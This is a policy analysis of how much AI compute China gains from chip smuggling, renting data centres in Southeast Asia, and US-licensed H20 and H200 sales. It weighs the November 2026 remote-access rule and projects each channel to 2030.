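The ChinaTalk simulation for 2025 drew its inputs 200,000 times and gave a 90 per cent range of 176,000 to 565,000 H100e. Zakaria raised the lower bound on smuggling after the Supermicro news, which increased the median. Epoch AI gets a higher figure for 2025 mainly because it estimates about 30 per cent more chips. Its average chip is also about 19 per cent faster, because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the B200, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. For 2024, Zakaria counted all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as H100s, but about a third were probably older A100s. Using 103,000 H100e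 for that year would lower his total for smuggled chips from 452,000 to 415,000.

A study by the research group C4ADS (2026) used only written records. In Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At about $30,000 a chip, the price the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would have held roughly 440 chips. Together, these chips are about 0.1 per cent of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips identified in those records and considers its count almost certainly too low. The study is good evidence about routes and buyers, but it can't show whether the total is closer to 300,000 H100e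 or a million.

### Three growth rules for smuggled chips

The simplest projection assumes that smugglers bring in the same number of chips every year. Compute still grows under this assumption because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI estimates that the average smuggled chip was worth 0.94 H100e in 2024 and 1.71 in 2025, so compute tripled while the number of chips grew 1.7-fold. If the number had stayed at 280,000 in both years, compute would still have grown from 263,000 to 480,000 H100e. A projection that holds H100e constant instead of the number of chips will miss this growth.

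Another rule assumes that smugglers take a constant share of world output. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e was about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the capacity added worldwide each year has been growing about 2.5x a year. The table starts both rules from 480,000 H100e in 2025. For the rule that assumes a constant number of chips, it also assumes that chips get 1.41x faster each year, the trend in frontier training runs since 2018.

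| Year | 280,000 chips a year (H100e) | Constant share of world output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| 2026 | 680,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2027 | 950,000 | 3.0 million |
| 2028 | 1.3 million | 7.5 million |
| 2029 | 1.9 million | 19 million |
| 2030 | 2.7 million | 47 million |

The assumption of a constant share becomes implausible within a few years. Keeping the share constant would require nearly 5 million smuggled chips in 2030, more than 17 times as many as in 2025. Those chips would cost about $150 billion before any dealer's markup, based on the roughly $31,000 a chip that the Supermicro allegations imply. Shipments that large would also be hard to hide.

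Under the third rule, smuggling varies with price and the supply of other chips. Washington's H20 ban is the best evidence for this. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips or 44,000 H100e. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered. Dealers charge up to twice the manufacturer's price, so a shortage quickly makes smuggling more profitable.

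To apply this rule, an analyst starts with a constant number of chips and adds a fraction of any compute China loses elsewhere. If China loses access to 1 million H100e, smugglers would have to bring in 40,000 more B200s to replace a tenth of it within a year. Licensed chips reduce smuggling, since a company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. One episode is not enough to determine the fraction, so the analyst has to try several values.

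The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects much less smuggling than any of these rules would give. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports the institute's forecast that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. According to Gao, the institute expected China to have 8.8 million H100e by then, so about 620,000 H100e would be smuggled. That is less than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already brought in by the end of 2025, and only about 160,000 more than ChinaTalk's figure for that date.

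Smuggling could decline. Epoch AI points out that investigators have recently disrupted several large operations, and two alleged schemes account for most of the documented compute. But new smugglers can replace them, and the cases investigators find are not a random sample. A buyer who arranges his own shipments through a shell company may leave no import records and attract no reporters, unlike a large cloud company.

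### How much compute China rents

Estimates of rented compute range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e, but the upper figure covers all the compute that anyone in the world could rent, and Chinese companies are only some of the customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) derives that figure from the 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Removing the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers brings the total to about 9 million.

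King reached the lower figure by adding up the Chinese rentals in press reports and company statements. It leaves out unreported contracts, but she thinks the true amount is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's April count has a median of 1.03 million, which would be about 11 per cent of the rentable total. A projection should therefore start near 1 million and treat 9 million as a ceiling on what China could rent, not as the top of a probable range.

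ChinaTalk's newer *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented compute at about 1.2 million H100e in November 2026. That is roughly a fifth of China's supply, compared with more than a third in April. The share is lower because ChinaTalk used a new model with a much larger total for China's other compute, not because the amount of rented compute fell.

Much of the rented compute is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. From January to October 2026, data centres there whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e. About 94 per cent of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with such tenants is in three Johor data centres, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at a site in Batam run by the American company Oracle.

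These numbers are not fully consistent. If Chinese companies rented 1.03 million H100e in the April count and then gained most of another 700,000, they should now have more than 1.2 million. Either the April count was too high, other customers use part of the new capacity, or some of it is not yet in service. A starting figure of 1.2 million could easily be wrong by half a million.

Rented clusters are more useful for training than their share of total compute suggests. Their distance from China matters little if all the chips for a run are in the same place, though Zakaria thought in April that latency would keep Chinese companies from using foreign chips for large training runs. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on about 300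 servers their employer had rented there, then take it home. ChinaTalk now estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier training, because they are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. The 700,000 H100e added around Johor and Batam is more than four times what it would take to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days.

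Until November 2026, companies made these arrangements openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described them as lawful and reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. It also reported a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent gained access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips equal about 37,500 H100e.

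Before the US rule, forecasters expected rented compute to grow rapidly. The Institute for Progress projected that it would rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis expected the electrical power capacity that large Chinese cloud companies lease abroad to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, or about 1.26x a year. Compute would grow faster than power, because chips will deliver more computing per watt as they improve.

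One company can appear in both the smuggling and rental channels. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect the company of sending chips to China. If its 50,000 missing chips are in a data centre that Nvidia did not inspect, they may count as rented compute rather than smuggled chips. An analyst who takes the smuggling total from one source and the rental total from another may count them twice.

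### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Companies with a Chinese parent count as Chinese, and the rule treats Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way as China. According to a National Law Review (2026) analysis, the threshold equals 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, or 334 B200s. If the 300 servers that the four engineers used in Malaysia held eight chips each, they held 2,400 chips in total, more than three times the H100 threshold.

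An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources or workloads, even if only a digital network connects them. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take at least 211 sites just under the threshold, and using them together for a single training run would make them linked.

Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier has this knowledge. The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement applies when someone uses remote access to train models for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer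 therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a foreign company to do the training.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to a National Law Review (2026) article, an operator who starts using installed chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs authorisation. Operators who were already doing so before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS will decide each application individually and has not published the factors it will consider.

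To curb smuggling, BIS now separately requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. They still face the limit on serving Chinese customers, so Oracle can import chips to Batam under the exemption but needs a licence to rent a large cluster to Tencent. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern.

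The rule has two gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if someone files a report with BIS. This exemption could cover a lot of compute. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS has to decide how to check what they are used for.

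### Whether the rule will hold

BIS may lack the legal authority for part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. A company that sued could argue that BIS's support for the bill shows it did not already have the power.

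BIS now says that the main prohibition is not new. A rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS interprets this to include chips in a data centre where one Chinese customer remotely uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, some of the largest clusters in Johor may have been unlawful from the start, and BIS has invited the companies involved to disclose violations. BIS could also fall back on the older rule if a court strikes down the new one, though the 50 per cent test would miss a site shared among several Chinese customers.

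Enforcement is as uncertain as the law. The strongest penalty for a foreign operator that ignores the deadline is the loss of future American chips. That seriously threatens a company that wants to expand, but much less so one that has all the chips it needs and serves mainly Chinese customers. ChinaTalk also doubts the political commitment behind the rule. About a week after its release, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

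ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay Chinese developers, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the compute available for frontier training reaches a given level a little over a month later, measured at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute. This estimate covers only compute. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the capability of Chinese models, because their developers can learn from American ones.

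Early reports suggest that the rule already affects some developers. Lin relays a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu was late with its GLM-5.5 model, due in November, and that the restrictions could push the release into 2027. Someone familiar with another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expected the time between the company's major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign compute. Both accounts come from unnamed sources. American companies had also begun to block Chinese developers from training on their models' output, which could cause delays too.

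China's government has objected strongly but so far done little. A foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later the commerce ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need. A ministry researcher said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The two governments could therefore bargain over the rule in trade talks, so a projection to 2030 should include a case in which Washington relaxes it.

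### Whether rented compute is ungoverned

Before the rule, rented compute clearly met the definition of ungoverned compute. No mechanism in the chips limited what a Chinese customer could train, and in practice operators did not have to report their customers to anyone.

Under the new rule, rented compute remains ungoverned if the operator ignores the rule or the rental is below the threshold. A licensed operator has to know who its customers are, and BIS can refuse to renew its licence. But knowing that Alibaba rents 50,000 chips does not show whether Alibaba is using them for a frontier training run. Licensed rentals should stop counting as ungoverned only if the licence requires the operator to report or limit large training runs, and BIS has not said that it will.

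Analysts who want to know what China could do if relations broke down should leave out rented compute, because Washington and the host countries would cut it off first. But leaving it out of a projection of what Chinese developers can train next year would remove a third of their most useful compute. Showing rented compute on a separate line serves both purposes. A cut-off would also come too late for finished models, since a developer can copy a trained model to China in minutes or carry it there on a hard drive.

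### Whether renters would turn to smugglers

Chinese companies have switched between smuggling chips and renting compute abroad before. The OODA Loop article reports that people in the industry found smuggling harder by early 2025, while developers were renting in Malaysia. The H20 ban then showed that losing a lawful source can increase smuggling. A company that loses its rented cluster in Johor might look for chips on the grey market.

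Smugglers could not quickly replace all the rented foreign compute. Replacing 1.2 million rented H100e would take 480,000 B200s, about 1.7 times as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in all of 2025. Malaysia and Singapore have been important transit points, so the new licences for five countries make smuggling harder just as demand for it rises. A company that rents a cluster also gets a working building, power and Nvidia's technical support, which smugglers cannot supply.

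The greater danger may be the chips already in Southeast Asia. If an operator loses its Chinese customers and can't find others at the same price, it could sell thousands of servers to dealers in China, who will pay well above the manufacturer's price. Moving the servers to China would break US law, but the alleged Supermicro shipments suggest that the law may not prevent it. Strong demand for compute elsewhere reduces this risk, since the operator can probably rent its chips to someone else.

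Some of the lost demand will not go to smugglers. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as China's entire rented pool. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Companies in this position can wait for licences, buy Huawei's chips, rent inside the United States while the rule allows it, or make do with less compute. Large companies that depend on American suppliers also have more to lose from a smuggling case than small ones.

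### Low, middle and high paths

For smuggling, the paths give the compute that arrives each year, in addition to the 452,000 H100e already in the baseline.

| Year | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80,000 | 340,000 | 680,000 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 480,000 | 1.9 million |
| 2028 | 80,000 | 670,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2029 | 80,000 | 950,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2030 | 80,000 | 1.3 million | 5.4 million |

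The low path matches the growth implied by the Institute for Progress forecast up to 2027 and keeps the same growth rate afterward. Because chips keep getting faster, this path requires the number of smuggled chips to fall every year, so enforcement would have to keep improving.

On the middle path, smugglers bring in 150,000 chips a year, about as many as in 2024. This assumes that the loss of 2025's largest smuggling routes outweighs the rise in demand. The average chip starts at 1.6 H100e in 2025, between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures, and becomes 1.41x as fast each year.

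The high path starts with Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 smuggled chips a year and doubles it from 2027, as companies that have lost their rented clusters turn to smugglers. At $31,000 each, 560,000 chips would cost about $17 billion a year, or up to twice that with dealers' markups. The largest Chinese technology companies could afford this but would have to hide the purchases.

For rented compute, the paths give the amount in use at the end of each year, so the rows should not be added together.

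| End of year | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2027 | 120,000 | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 2028 | 120,000 | 2.2 million | 4.5 million |
| 2029 | 120,000 | 3.6 million | 7.2 million |
| 2030 | 120,000 | 5.7 million | 11.5 million |

On the low path, BIS enforces the February deadline and refuses nearly all applications, and a tenth of today's rented compute survives in small clusters and behind undetected intermediaries. On the high path, a court strikes down the rule, Washington trades it away, or BIS interprets the recommender exemption so broadly that the rule hardly matters. Rented compute then reaches the 2.8 million that the Institute for Progress expected for 2027. After that it grows 1.6x a year, a rate that combines SemiAnalysis's figure for growth in power with an assumed 1.3x a year improvement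 in computing per watt. The middle path is half the high path from 2027, as it would be if the rule stopped about half of what Chinese companies would otherwise rent.

The smuggling and rental paths depend on each other. The high smuggling path includes demand from companies that can no longer rent, so it belongs with the low rental path. Adding the two high paths together would count that demand twice. Even with high smuggling, China loses compute overall at first. In 2027, doubling the number of smuggled chips adds 950,000 H100e, while strict enforcement removes about 2.7 million that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented.

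## What licences for the H20 and H200 change

Washington also adds directly to China's pool of ungoverned compute when it licenses chip sales there. The chips it has licensed have no governance mechanism, so they count as ungoverned once they arrive. In 2026, however, most of the approved chips did not reach Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing would not let them in. Counting approvals as deliveries will therefore overstate the pool.

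### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted the sales. The administration allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reported that Chinese regulators banned companies from buying the H20 that autumn. Nvidia was also planning the B30A for the Chinese market, with half the silicon and half the speed of its best Blackwell chip, the B300. In November 2025, President Trump refused to allow it.

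On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Under the rule BIS issued on 13 January 2026, it considers each licence application individually instead of presuming it will refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. For each type of chip, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to US customers for domestic use. The exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

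A day after the rule, Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and its AMD counterpart, the MI325X. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects the tariff then. CNAS suggests that taxing the chips as imports may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. It also notes that the administration can change the cap or approve sales above it at any time.

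BIS approved applications quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to process them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to totals published on 19 November in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

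Beijing was less willing to allow the sales. In January its customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that none had arrived by May. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. That month The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

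In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. The report, carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, also said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. In the quarter to 25 October, it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

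News since then is mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November. But according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*, senators from Trump's party are investigating the approvals, and one threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before the White House agreed on 1 December that he would testify.

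### Permission, shipment and installation

The published figures for the H200 describe different stages of a sale, and they differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Reuters' sources counted in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
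| Nvidia's sales imply | about 80,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Several large companies received | about 10,000 each | By early November 2026 |
| Owners installed | no published figure | |

The committee's records mark the approved applications "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals are evidence of what Washington would accept, not of how much compute China gained.

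The estimate of 80,000 chips divides Nvidia's $2.4 billion by $30,000, roughly what Chinese universities and institutes paid for each restricted chip in the C4ADS records. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would cost $18 billion at the same price. Earlier sales can't explain the difference. Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's July testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. China also accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter before, according to *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong and had not yet booked them as sales. Otherwise, the anonymous sources' figure of 600,000 is probably much too high.

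The number that reached the mainland is easier to bound. The total would be 100,000 H200s if all ten approved companies received 10,000 each, and 30,000 if only three did. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with the upper part of this range. About 80,000 H200s is therefore a reasonable figure for 2026, and it adds less than 5 per cent to the 1.8 million baseline.

Analysts should leave chips in a Hong Kong warehouse out of the pool but keep tracking them. These chips are already made, so if the figure of 600,000 is right, China could add a third to its 2025 baseline soon after a policy change in Beijing. Nvidia's halt might not prevent this, since the chips have already left the United States. Their owners would still need servers, network equipment and electricity to train models with them.

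### What each chip adds

One H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100. The two chips have the same logic die and differ only in memory. The H200 has six stacks of a newer type of HBM instead of the H100's five, which gives it about 40 per cent more memory bandwidth, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025).

The H20 adds much less to training capacity than the H200. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s make up about 12 per cent of the baseline, while the same number of H200s would equal 1.5 million H100e. The H20 is strong at inference, so a licence for it helps training mostly by freeing other chips from that work, while H200s can go straight into a training cluster.

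The B30A shows how the choice of unit can mislead. The Institute for Progress describes it as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and almost twice as powerful as the H100. Those multiples are based on TPP, which for a Blackwell chip reflects speed in a 4-bit format that older chips lack. At 8-bit precision, a B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion, so the B30A, which is half a B300, is worth about 1.3 H100e. Khan and colleagues think the 8-bit figure is better for training, because in December 2025 they found no evidence that leading developers were training large models in the 4-bit format.

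H200s would also be old by the time buyers installed them in 2027. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, and recent generations of chips have been used for frontier training for about four years, so one that arrived at the end of 2026 would have little more than a year of frontier use left. Chinese developers have a reason to use it for longer, because it is about 32 per cent faster than Huawei's 910C, and Huawei plans no chip that matches it before the last quarter of 2027. Khan and colleagues estimate that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s, but a government that wanted an H200 cluster could pay the difference.

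### What think tanks expected

CNAS estimated that the 50 per cent cap would allow exports of about 890,000 H200-equivalents. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and judged that two million of them were H200s. It assumed that 85 per cent of those H200s went to US customers, so a cap of half those sales would allow 850,000. AMD's MI325X accounts for the rest. CNAS did not expect the cap to rise much, because American buyers had already switched to Blackwell. If Washington also licensed the H100 and every other chip that the rule makes eligible, the total would be 2.3 million.

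BIS had approved 879,000 chips by May, almost exactly CNAS's estimate of the cap. If that estimate is right, Washington used up nearly the whole cap in six months, and further approvals on that scale would require a higher cap or a newer chip.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the same 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent from a "projected 2026 baseline". That percentage implies a baseline of about 356,000 H100e, a fifth of the 1.8 million China already had at the end of 2025. This is close to the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, so the baseline appears to be a year's production instead of the total stock. Compared with the stock of 1.8 million, 890,000 H200s are an increase of 49 per cent.

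In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion from December 2025, former US official Chris McGuire considered a larger export volume of three million H200s in 2026, which would roughly restore China's old share of Nvidia's revenue. He estimated that this would at least triple the computing power China could add that year. The newer estimate of Chinese production, 1.1 million H100e, supports his claim, since adding three million H200s would multiply the total by 3.7. But three million is more H200s than Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and more than three times the cap. The applications for 3.4 million chips show that sellers expected demand on this scale.

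The Institute for Progress made the most detailed projection, for the B30A. It compares how much of the compute produced in 2026 the US and China would each receive. In this projection, American companies make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, and Chinese companies make the equivalent of 167,000. US customers buy three quarters of the American chips that China does not buy. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the US receives 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1.

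The institute then assumes that China buys 26 per cent of the chips Nvidia planned to make, in line with China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. That gives China about 1.1 million more B300-equivalents. The American advantage drops to 4.0x if Nvidia can produce extra chips to meet the demand and to about 3.3x if it has to take them from other customers. In the most extreme case, with all American chip companies selling freely, China receives slightly more than the US.

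The 31x starting point is too high for a realistic comparison. The institute calculates 11.7x if smugglers take 4 per cent of American chips. Chinese production has also turned out higher than the institute assumed, at 1.1 million H100e, or about 290,000 B300s on the TPP scale. Including both this figure and the smuggling lowers the advantage without exports to about 9x, and licensed B30As would then reduce it to 3.7x. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than a fall from 31x to under 4x.

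Khan and colleagues found that unlimited H200 exports would shrink the US advantage from 21–49x to 1.2–6.7x. The result depends partly on demand in China and partly on whether American developers start using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 can't perform.

| Projection | Chips assumed | H100e added | Increase on the 1.8 million baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and IAPS | 890,000 H200-equivalents | 890,000 | 49% |
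| CNAS, all eligible chips | 2.3 million H200-equivalents | 2.3 million | 128% |
| CFR | 3 million H200s | 3 million | 167% |
| Institute for Progress | about 2.2 million B30As | about 2.8 million | 156% |

These projections are still useful as estimates of what a licence would do if both governments allowed the shipments, but none of them describes what happened in 2026.

### Entering a licence in the projection

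A licence goes into the projection as a flow in the year when the chips start work:

net addition = chips installed × H100e per chip − Chinese production displaced − smuggling displaced.

Suppose for now that a licence displaces nothing and that all 890,000 H200-equivalents arrive at once. They raise the baseline from 1.8 to 2.69 million H100e, a factor of 1.49. This delays the point at which the frontier requirement outgrows the baseline by the time the requirement takes to grow by the same factor. At fourfold annual growth, that is ln 1.49 / ln 4, or 0.29 years (about three and a half months). At threefold growth it is about four and a half months, and at twofold growth about seven.

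The licensed chips would also add proportionally less if they arrived later. By the end of 2026, Chinese production and smuggling on the middle path would bring the pool to about 3.2 million H100e. The same licence would then add only 28 per cent, equal to about two months of growth at fourfold a year.

Unlike a single licence, one that Washington repeats each year can change the pool's growth rate. In the table, the pool without licences grows 1.5x a year from 1.8 million at the end of 2025, as in the earlier test of the baseline. Each policy starts with 890,000 H100e in 2026, and no licensed chips wear out. The last column shows the extra time the licences are worth at the end of 2030 if the frontier grows 4x a year.

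| Policy | End of 2026 (H100e) | End of 2028 (H100e) | End of 2030 (H100e) | Average growth per year | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licences | 2.7 million | 6.1 million | 13.7 million | 1.50x | none |
| H200s once | 3.6 million | 7.0 million | 14.6 million | 1.52x | half a month |
| The same number of H200s every year | 3.6 million | 8.7 million | 18.1 million | 1.59x | 2.4 months |
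| The same number of chips, 1.41x faster each year | 3.6 million | 10.0 million | 23.6 million | 1.67x | 4.7 months |
| Licensed compute grows 2.5x a year | 3.6 million | 14.8 million | 71 million | 2.09x | 14 months |

The compute added by the one-off licence becomes a smaller share of the pool because the rest of the pool grows, falling to about 6 per cent by the end of 2030.

The last row shows what could happen if Washington applied the 50 per cent cap to a newer chip each year. The cap would rise with American purchases, which are assumed to grow as fast as the world's additions of AI compute have since 2024. The pool would then grow by an average of 2.09x a year, slightly faster than the frontier on the 2x path but slower than on the 3x or 4x path. Cost would probably limit China's purchases before the cap did. If an H100e costs $30,000 in 2026 and performance per dollar keeps improving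 at its recent rate, the 2030 purchases alone would cost about $210 billion.

Licensing Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, could let China buy more than four times as much compute as the H200 cap allows. Nvidia accounts for 63 per cent of the American output in the Institute for Progress calculation, or about 4.3 million B300-equivalents in 2026. If US customers bought three quarters of them, a 50 per cent cap would let China buy about 1.6 million, worth roughly 4 million H100e at 8-bit precision. Trump has suggested that Blackwell sales might come in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). By then Blackwell will be about as far behind Nvidia's best chips as the H200 is now. A policy of always selling China chips two generations old would let licensed compute grow as fast as American compute, with a delay.

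### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales argue that Nvidia's chips take customers from Huawei and so slow the growth of Chinese production. Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang had argued that keeping American companies out would benefit their Chinese competitors.

In the short run, a licence would leave the pool no larger only if it led Chinese chipmakers to produce 890,000 fewer H100e, about 80 per cent of their 2026 output. Such an offset is more plausible over a longer period. On the central path, Chinese factories make about 13.7 million H100e from 2026 to 2030, so a one-off licence would be cancelled out if it lowered that total by 6.5 per cent.

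Khan and colleagues doubt that even this would happen. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so an imported chip adds to the total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Huawei raised its prices sharply in September 2026, which supports their view because a company losing customers would be unlikely to do that. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington allows, as it did by banning the H20 and then restricting the H200.

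Sales could more plausibly slow Huawei by holding back its software. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's working, which improves Huawei's software for everyone else. Khan and colleagues concede that a complete ban could improve Huawei's software in this way. They reply that DeepSeek was already working with Huawei while it owned Nvidia chips, and that better software doesn't help if Huawei can't produce enough hardware.

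Licensed sales could also reduce smuggling. On the middle path, smugglers bring in 340,000 H100e in 2026. Even if a full licence stopped all of this, the pool would still gain 550,000 H100e. A licence probably would not stop all of it, because some buyers want Blackwell chips, which no licence covers. Permission from Washington is also not enough to shrink the grey market, because approved chips that stay in Hong Kong do not compete with smuggled ones. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA.

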